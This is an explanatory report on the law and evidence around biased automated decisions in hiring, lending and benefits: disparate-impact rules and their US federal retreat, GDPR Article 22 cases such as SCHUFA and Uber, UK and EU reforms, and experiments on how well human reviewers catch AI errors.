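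Employers also worry that choosing a model for its effect on racial balance is itself disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held that this unlawfully discriminated against those who had passed, because the city had no strong basis for thinking it would lose a disparate-impact case. But the Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone. An employer is therefore much safer comparing models before launch than replacing one after seeing who passed.

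### Proxies

A model can still use sex or race indirectly after they are deleted from the data, because a postcode may reveal race and a gap in employment may reveal motherhood. Federal agencies under the previous administration warned in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024) that automated systems can correlate data with protected classes and so produce discriminatory outcomes.

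Using a proxy that exactly matches a protected characteristic can be direct discrimination. In *James v. Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), an English council let people of pension age swim for free. At the time, women reached pension age at 60 and men at 65, so a man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found direct discrimination even though the council only wanted to help pensioners.

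Most proxies are more loosely linked to sex or race. An auditor can look for them by training a second model to predict people's sex or race from the inputs. If it predicts well, the original model could do so too, even if no single input is a strong predictor. The auditor can then remove a suspect input and retrain the original model. If accuracy hardly changes and the disparity shrinks, the employer will find it difficult to justify keeping the input. If the input predicts performance equally well within each group, the employer has a much stronger case for keeping it. Since January 2026, Illinois law has barred employers from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups when they use AI in hiring.

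### Auditing one decision at a time

Group statistics don't reveal which applicants lost out. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a method that examines each decision separately. It changes the candidate's protected characteristics, and any proxies the auditor has listed, to those of the advantaged group, but leaves the qualifications alone. It then runs both versions through the hiring model and flags the decision if the outcome differs.

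Barach had no access to a real hiring system, so he trained a model on US census records and used an income above $50,000 as a stand-in for being selected. The model's inputs included sex, race and whether the person was over 40. On 14,653 test records, it selected women at 7.8% of the rate for men.

The audit flagged 8.0% of decisions. In 0.9% of all decisions, the model had rejected someone it would have selected if they were moved into the advantaged group. In the other 7.1%, it must have selected someone it would have rejected after that move, which is odd because moving people into the advantaged group should rarely hurt them.

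Barach reports that the size of the score change identified altered decisions with an accuracy of 0.963, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Flagging people by group membership scored 0.672. But he defines an altered decision by the same re-scoring, so the high accuracy is mainly circular. Reviewing the 5% of files with the largest changes uncovered 55% of the wrongly rejected candidates, but finding 90% of them required reviewing 54% of the files. An auditor doesn't need this ranking, because running the model twice already produces the complete list of altered decisions.

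One rejected candidate's score rose from 28.1 to 66.3 after the change. The software attributed 21.5 of the about 38 points' difference to sex (9.83), age (7.16) and race (4.52). The breakdown comes from a simplified copy of the model, so an employer shouldn't present it as a full account of the rejection.

The basic test is still useful because if changing only an applicant's sex changes the result, the applicant has evidence of disparate treatment in their own case, much like the iTutorGroup applicant who used a second date of birth. Finding no change proves less. When Barach reversed every flagged decision, the ratio for women rose only from 0.078 to 0.449, because education and working hours were also correlated with sex. And if a model never receives sex or race as an input, the audit finds nothing unless someone has listed the right proxies.

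### Who has to look for bias?

In Great Britain, public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality between groups. The Court of Appeal of England and Wales applied this duty to live facial recognition in *R (Bridges) v. South Wales Police* (2020). The police had used cameras in Cardiff to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued that the police had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women and ethnic minorities.

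The vendor would not reveal its training data, which it regarded as commercially confidential. The court found this understandable but held that the police still had to meet their own duty, which they could not delegate. The police also could not rely on their figures for correct and false matches. The system almost immediately deleted the faces of people it had not matched, so nobody knew how many women or members of ethnic minorities it had scanned, and the police couldn't calculate error rates without those totals.

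Bridges won on this point without proving that the software was biased. The police broke the law because they did not take reasonable steps to find out whether it was, either directly or through independent testing. A benefits agency that buys a model relying on a vendor's assurances could lose for the same reason. The duty is to investigate, so an agency that does this properly and finds a disparity may still be able to justify using the system. Private lenders and employers generally have no such duty.

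New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows private employers to use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least 10 business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can lawfully publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but claimants can then use that ratio as initial evidence of discrimination.

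For tools that give scores, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which can hide a disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 520 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 70 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

Many employers have also decided that the law doesn't apply to them, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in early 2024 and found 18 published audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. In *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, Mills (2026) reports that the city has since begun its own investigations and issued its first fines, but doesn't name any employer that paid one.

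### Getting the data for a bias test

To compare groups, a company needs to know who belongs to them. The GDPR generally bans using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. The AI Act already made an exception for vendors of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the EU extended this exception to a wider range of AI models and systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

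The company must show that using the data is strictly necessary, and it must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would do. It must also pseudonymise the data, control access to it, limit onward sharing and delete it in good time. The change permits testing but does not require it. A lender will now find it harder to claim that data protection law prevented it from checking for racial bias, but it may still have no data on ethnicity.

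US lenders have a similar difficulty because Regulation B generally forbids them to ask about race or sex except in mortgage applications. Their analysts often estimate race from surnames and addresses instead, which introduces errors.

### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025 President Trump signed *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order instructed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules and to review their pending cases. It also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state laws on disparate impact.

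On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the agency's guidelines were unconstitutional. The Office considers disparate-impact claims lawful only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination, and it wants three limits on them. An employer would need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The claimant would have to prove that this specific practice caused the disparity. The claimant would also have to identify an equally effective alternative, and would lose if the alternative's cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. Under this last limit, a model only 0.2 points less accurate might not count as an alternative.

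The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported that the EEOC planned to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule, effective January 2027. By October the White House was reviewing the proposal, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines never had the force of a statute, since the EEOC can make binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Courts may therefore keep using the four-fifths ratio and the z statistic. The withdrawal could also hurt defendants, because employers would lose the official method for proving that a test is job-related.

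Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026. In lending, the CFPB removed a disparate-impact rule that had been in Regulation B since 1977, according to NCLC. It is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

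None of this repealed a statute. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the June opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The main change is that claimants can no longer expect the federal government to bring these cases for them.

| Area | Can private claimants still bring an impact claim? |
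|---|---|
| Employment: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes, under Title VII, after filing a charge with the EEOC |
| Employment: age | Yes, under a 2005 Supreme Court ruling, though some appeals courts exclude job applicants |
| Housing, including mortgages | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling |
| Other credit | Uncertain under federal law |
| State law | Yes, in many states |

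The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion does not cover age claims, which are central to *Mobley v. Workday*, a pending suit over AI software used to screen job applicants. Lenders still risk liability under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*.

In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general declared in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate impact liability remains lawful and that neither the president nor a federal agency can rewrite acts of Congress. The guidance creates no new obligations, but companies can see from it who is likely to enforce the existing ones. California, which joined the guidance, also has employment rules from October 2025 that let a court consider whether an employer tested its system for bias. An employer that stops testing because of the federal change would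 weaken its defence in California.

### Should unintended impact be unlawful?

The state attorneys general argue that disparate-impact claims remove barriers that exclude people for no good reason and expose disguised intentional discrimination. AI strengthens this argument because a model can learn from old hiring decisions to prefer men without anyone intending it, and a law that punished only intentional discrimination would leave the rejected women without a remedy.

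The Office of Legal Counsel objects that almost every job requirement affects some protected group more than another. It argues that employers who fear a lawsuit will therefore manage their workforce numbers by race, which is the discrimination Title VII was supposed to end. It also objects to the burden of the studies used to prove that a requirement is job-related. For one common type of study, the Uniform Guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation, which the Office considers more than a small employer could reasonably handle.

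The worry about quotas has some basis, as New Haven's treatment of its firefighters shows. But the city lost that case, so employers can also be held liable for overcorrecting. The worry is weakest when an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity is available before launch, because the employer can adopt it without using a quota or taking a result away from anyone.

The proposed limits would also change the law more than their name suggests. The Office of Legal Counsel lists aptitude tests and high school graduation among the requirements that courts should presume to be job-related. The power company in *Griggs* required a diploma and used an intelligence test, and it lost the case. The office replies that the case involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. That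 may be true, but the Supreme Court did not base its decision on that risk.

The current Supreme Court may nevertheless agree with the office. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it restricted a similar rule in voting law to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. State laws on disparate impact would remain in force if the justices merely read Title VII the same way, but they could be struck down if the justices held that the Constitution forbids governments to impose this kind of liability.

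## When does human review count in law?

If an employer's model rejects too many women, showing that a manager signed off every rejection does little to answer a discrimination claim. But the sign-off may determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR, which limits automated decisions in Europe, applies. Article 22 covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so companies have an incentive to add a human reviewer. Courts and regulators then have to determine whether the reviewer made any difference to the decisions.

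### What Article 22 forbids

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and either has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Ending someone's benefits has legal effects. The GDPR's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as further examples of decisions the article covers.

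The Court of Justice reads the right "not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition that binds the organisation even if nobody objects, although the wording sounds as if people have to object first. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also calls it a general ban.

The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, need either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must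 contain its own safeguards.

The timing of the review therefore matters. If a loan officer properly reviews an application before the bank refuses it, Article 22 doesn't apply. If the officer looks at the file only after the applicant complains, the refusal was still solely automated, and the bank needs one of the three exceptions to make it lawful.

### Why a token review does not count

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22's ban by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the system's output without influencing the result doesn't count as human involvement.

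It is harder to prove that a particular review was a token one. Suppose loan officers look at 1,000 applications with scores below 600 and approve four of them. The officers may be rubber-stamping the score, or the score may be good enough that they rarely find a reason to depart from it. A court couldn't tell which from the number of approvals alone. It would want to know what the officers read, how long they spent on each file and what happened when they disagreed with the score.

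Two Dutch courts disagreed about human review in a case that drivers from Portugal and the UK brought against Uber. The company said it had dismissed them for fraud only after employees had looked at their cases. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the appeal court found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding information needed to explain the decisions. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the ruling, plus €4,000 for each further day.

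### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In the cases against Uber, the same company ran the software and dismissed the drivers. In credit scoring, a bureau calculates the score and a lender acts on it, so each can say the other made the decision.

A German woman whom the Court of Justice calls OQ was refused a loan because of a score from the credit bureau SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her information about her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but it kept the inputs and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ sued the authority in Wiesbaden.

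The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the lender, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to tell her. In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly. It held that a bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates the probability that someone will repay and a third party "draws strongly" on that figure in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with them.

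All three conditions were then met. The score was a decision, SCHUFA produced it automatically, and it affected OQ significantly because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan to someone with a low score. SCHUFA could still rely on an exception if a valid German law authorised the practice. The only possible one was a law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide.

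The judgment also affects lenders that employ loan officers. If an officer signs each refusal but nearly always follows the bureau's score, the score is still the bureau's decision under Article 22. If the officer weighs the score against payslips, savings and the purpose of the loan, the bank may not be drawing strongly on the score, which would then not be a decision under Article 22.

The Court did not define "strongly". A bank that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores probably meets the test and one that refuses 55% probably does not, but the wide range in between is unclear. The bureau's own legal position also depends on how its customers use the score, which it may not know. Courts disagree about how much of this the claimant has to establish, as the Austrian and German rulings on credit scores show.

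### Uber's €825 million fine

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, filed a complaint on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The group objected to how Uber informed them, sent their data outside the EU and disconnected them automatically. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, received the complaint, but its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, led the investigation because Uber's main European office is in Amsterdam. According to the CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 over the information it gave drivers and €290 million in 2024 over the data transfers.

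The third part of the complaint led to a fine of €824,990,000, which the Dutch authority announced on 21 August 2026. From 2018 to 2022, Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Low ratings could also lead to a temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, to a permanent one (PPC Land, 2026).

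The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account earns nothing from the platform. Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair, said the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being", in a statement quoted by the law firm Pearl Cohen. Uber also breached Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026).

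Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. It says that its policies include human review and let drivers challenge a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never permanently deactivated anyone without human review. It also says that few people were affected, since it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Drivers can challenge a suspension only after they have lost access to work, so the chance to do so doesn't rebut the main finding. The fact that a suspension is short doesn't rebut it either, if the driver depends on that week's income. The appeal may have to resolve the factual dispute about permanent deactivations. The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud.

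The size of the fine is easier to question. IO+ puts it at 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover. The maximum, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber €824.99m over automated driver dismissals* (Vimal, 2026), is 4%, which would have been about €1.78 billion. The authority used Uber's turnover for 2025, three years after the infringements it examined. The law firm Cripps reports that Uber has stopped these practices and appealed. Sterling notes that courts often reduce or overturn large fines after years of appeals. The Swiss group PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for drivers.

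The authority found no human intervention at all, so the decision offers little guidance to a company whose staff look at each case for only a few seconds. The 2023 appeal ruling is more useful on that point.

### The UK's more permissive rules

Since 5 February 2026, UK organisations have been allowed to make most significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards. Under Article 22A, an organisation judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone). Article 22B restricts the use of sensitive data, Article 22C lists the safeguards, and Article 22D lets the government make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

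| | EU: Article 22 | UK: Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned, with three exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | Explicit consent, or a substantial public interest if a contract makes the decision necessary or the law requires or authorises it |
| Safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to give one's view and a chance to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision |

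UK organisations also can't base an automated decision on a "recognised legitimate interest", which is one of the public-interest purposes that Parliament has approved in advance. A private lender that scores ordinary financial data will rarely need one.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May. In June the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) still described the guidance as a draft, so anyone relying on it should check for a final version. The ICO plans to use the guidance as a basis for a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

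Under the draft, human involvement must be active, and reviewers should have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system doesn't count as involvement because it happens before there is an individual case to decide, as the law firm Covington explains on its blog, Inside Privacy (2026). A bank therefore can't argue that its credit committee was involved in every refusal because the committee chose the threshold of 600.

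The draft does not settle whether a lender's points table makes decisions. Under the draft, a system does not make a decision if it merely applies a rule that people have already set, such as declining a certain type of payment card. A lender could argue that its points table does the same, but the table combines several facts to estimate an applicant's risk, which looks more like the "analysis or consideration" that the ICO associates with a decision. The lender's argument weakens as the score replaces more judgment.

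Organisations may also struggle to predict which decisions are significant. A frozen bank account may be a minor nuisance for someone with three other accounts but a disaster for someone whose rent is due. The draft advises organisations to give everyone the safeguards unless they can confidently tell who would be significantly affected.

Companies have less need to prove that a person was involved under the UK rules than under the EU's. A UK lender can openly automate its refusals and review those that applicants contest. It still has reason to exaggerate its staff's role, because a decision with meaningful human involvement needs none of the safeguards in Article 22C. On the same day, the ICO published evidence that many recruiters had wrongly described their tools as mere decision support.

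### Will the EU follow?

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. The new text would begin with the circumstances in which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of with a person's right not to be subject to them.

The more important change in the Commission's proposal is to the exception for contracts, where automation could be "necessary" even if a person could have made the same decision. Under the 2018 guidelines, a company cannot call automation necessary if it can achieve the same aim in a less intrusive way. A bank with 50 applications a day may find it hard to show necessity, since a few loan officers could handle them. An employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job has a stronger case under the guidelines.

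EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It is plausible that automated decisions would become the default, because under the proposal companies would no longer have to explain why they didn't use staff. It is less certain that human intervention would become a formality, since the proposal would keep the right to it. That would depend, as it does today, on reviewers' authority and the information available to them.

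The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the Commission's rewrite and the accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) in its first compromise draft, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft*. The Council's later draft, *Digital Omnibus* (21 May 2026), restored the recital. It restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but adds that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret unclear words such as "necessary", so this one could achieve much of what the Commission wanted.

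EU member states agreed on their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, summarises the position's changes to the rules on sensitive data, AI training, cookies and security incidents, but mentions no changes to Article 22. This suggests that the Council did not adopt the Commission's full rewrite of that article, although a summary of a 179-page text could easily omit a short recital.

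None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and that its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. Until Parliament and the Council agree, companies in the EU must comply with the existing ban.

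### What the AI Act requires of overseers

Article 22 concerns how an organisation made a decision. Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns how the vendor built the system. From December 2027, vendors of listed high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate for the system, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
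- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The vendor can build these measures into the product or tell the deployer what to put in place. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act doesn't require a second reviewer for most systems. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, where at least two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

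A system can meet Article 14 without anyone reviewing a decision. If a lender buys software with a clear "override" button and then sends out every refusal automatically, the vendor has complied with Article 14, but the lender's decisions are still solely automated. If a loan officer instead reviews each file thoroughly, using an old scoring system that the AI Act doesn't cover, neither Article 14 nor Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

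Article 14 is still useful to someone challenging a decision. If the vendor's instructions warn that the score is unreliable for self-employed people, a loan officer who did not know this could not have properly reviewed a self-employed applicant's score.

### Officials who rely on a recommendation

UK public bodies must also follow older rules about how officials use their powers. In 1976 a newly elected majority on the council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped a plan to abolish its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered the council to carry it out. The House of Lords held the order unlawful because the minister had no adequate basis for concluding that the council was acting unreasonably. Lord Diplock said that a decision maker must ask the right question and "take reasonable steps to acquaint himself with the relevant information".

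This is now known as the *Tameside* duty, and it applies to an official who acts on an AI recommendation just as it applied to a minister. Suppose a council's software ranks a homeless family low for housing. If the family's file contains a doctor's letter that the software can't read, an official who relies on the ranking without opening the letter may not have made reasonable inquiries. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson, a council may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain where the system's key inputs came from, why they were relevant or how good they were.

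The council decides how much to investigate, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable council could have thought its inquiries sufficient. An official doesn't have to recalculate every score, but a court is more likely to find a breach of duty if there was a specific warning sign, such as the doctor's letter or a known fault in the software.

An official who makes thorough inquiries can still act unlawfully by giving up a choice that the law requires them to make. If a statute lets the council offer temporary housing, permanent housing or help with rent, but staff can only accept or reject the software's suggestion, the council has restricted its own discretion. The law firm Pinsent Masons gives a similar example of a "yes/no" step after an algorithm's recommendation. Solicitors Journal's *AI and public law* warns that if the software has in effect made the decision, a court may regard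 this as unlawful delegation. These rules apply whether or not the GDPR would class the decision as solely automated.

### California's definition

California's privacy regulator has one of the clearest legal definitions of human involvement. Under its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the decision counts as automated, and people have rights to notice and access and, in some cases, to opt out.

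The rules don't require a business to involve a human. California legislators went further for employees in Senate Bill 7, which would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing it was too broad. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, introduced a new version in 2026 as Senate Bill 947.

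### Testing a review

These laws differ in scope, but a reader can examine almost any review by asking who carries it out, when, with what information and with what power to change the result.

| Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Someone trained in the type of decision and in the system's known weaknesses | Someone who only built the system, or who can't say what the score means |
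| When? | Before the decision takes effect, with enough time to read the file | Only after a complaint, or in a few seconds |
| With what information? | The score, the main reasons for it and the documents behind it | The score alone |
| With what power? | The reviewer can choose any outcome that the rules allow | The reviewer can only confirm, or needs permission to disagree |

Suppose a bank's loan officer reviews 150 proposed refusals in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, or three minutes each. The officer has ten years' experience and sees the score and the credit report, but not the applicant's payslips or letters. To approve a loan against the score, the officer needs a manager's signature, and no manager has given one in the past year.

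The bank does well on the first question, and the review takes place before the refusal. Three minutes may be enough for a simple application. But the officer can't notice that the income is wrong without seeing a payslip, and has no real power to act on a doubt. A court would probably treat these refusals as solely automated. To change that, the bank would have to provide the documents and let the officer approve loans without a signature, at least up to a certain amount. More training wouldn't help, because the officer's skill isn't the problem.

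This would cost money, and the bank may decide it isn't worthwhile for small loans. If one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, the bank can instead automate these refusals, tell applicants that it does so, and have the officer spend half an hour on each refusal that an applicant contests. That would be easier to defend than having the officer sign 150 decisions a day.

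## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

A loan officer who has the applicant's payslips, enough time and the power to approve a loan would probably meet the legal tests of human involvement, but may still agree with a wrong score. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use automated advice, and in most of them reviewers let a large share of the errors through.

### What earlier research found

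Under the AI Act, overseers should stay aware of automation bias, which researchers first noticed in aviation. The bias can lead reviewers to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research and concluded that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

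People also accept advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. A reviewer who shares a system's prejudice is therefore unlikely to correct it. Some reviewers add a prejudice of their own. In several parts of the United States, judges often overrode software that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

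### Experiments on hiring and lending

Few experiments have tested people who hire or lend for a living. In one from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

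The professionals chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition and decided how much of a loan to repay. Professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade.

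The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who decided without AI favoured women, those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the discriminatory AI discriminated against women. The professionals also often overruled the AI. Even when its recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

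The payments gave them a reason to accept the discrimination, because the generic AI was more accurate than the fair AI in the researchers' tests (about 91% against 85%). An employer that rewards recruiters only for results creates a similar incentive. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination.

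Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people agreed with the AI much more closely. Their 528 participants came from a general online panel and had four minutes to pick three of five candidates for a job. One candidate was unqualified. The other four were about equally good, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. When a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates for a well-paid job, about 90% of participants picked more white candidates. When it recommended only the others, about 91% picked more of those. People who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted towards them in some conditions, and hiring experience made no clear difference.

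The four candidates were equally good and participants had to pick an odd number, so they could follow the AI without choosing a weaker candidate. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people will hire a worse candidate because an AI recommends them. But real shortlists often contain near-ties, and an employer that breaks every tie in favour of white candidates is discriminating.

### Experiments in medicine

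Medical trials can measure missed errors more directly, because experts can agree on the right diagnosis beforehand. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

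For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, while those who saw the unaltered suggestions scored 84.9%. The scores cover all six cases, so if the planted errors did harm only where they appeared, the loss in those three cases was about twice the overall gap. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether the misled doctors would have done better on their own. An earlier study of 223 healthcare professionals did make that comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong advice pushed their accuracy significantly below its normal level.

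### Where people and AI did better together

Other studies are more encouraging. O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, had nine general cardiologists assess the records of 107 real patients. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from a language model and one without. Specialists who didn't know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones. The cardiologists also caught some findings the model had made up. In one case, the model described an abnormality of the heart muscle that was not in the scan report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. The trial did not count the made-up findings that the cardiologists missed or test the model alone.

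*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied debt lawsuits in which the court may rule against someone who never responded. Before it does, someone must check that the creditor's papers meet each legal requirement. People who used an AI assistant that cited passages from the file were more accurate and 24 to 34% faster than people who worked alone. The task suits this kind of help because a reviewer can open the cited page and see whether it supports the assistant's claim.

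Reviewers can improve on a system that is more accurate than they are. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people answered quiz questions in teams with AIs. Alone, the people got slightly more than a third of the questions right. The teams got 81.7% right, compared with about three quarters from picking the best AI on the team for each question. People gave an answer that differed from both AIs' answers only 7.7% of the time, so they contributed mostly by choosing between the AIs.

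Some evidence also comes from everyday work. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a risk score when deciding which reports to investigate. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that the staff overrode many wrong scores. The staff also knew what the caller had alleged, so they could compare the score with that.

### What UK recruiters do in practice

Participants in an experiment have to look at every case, whereas recruiters with thousands of applications can skip some. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, is based on evidence from more than 30 employers who spoke voluntarily to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Most said their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose who went through.

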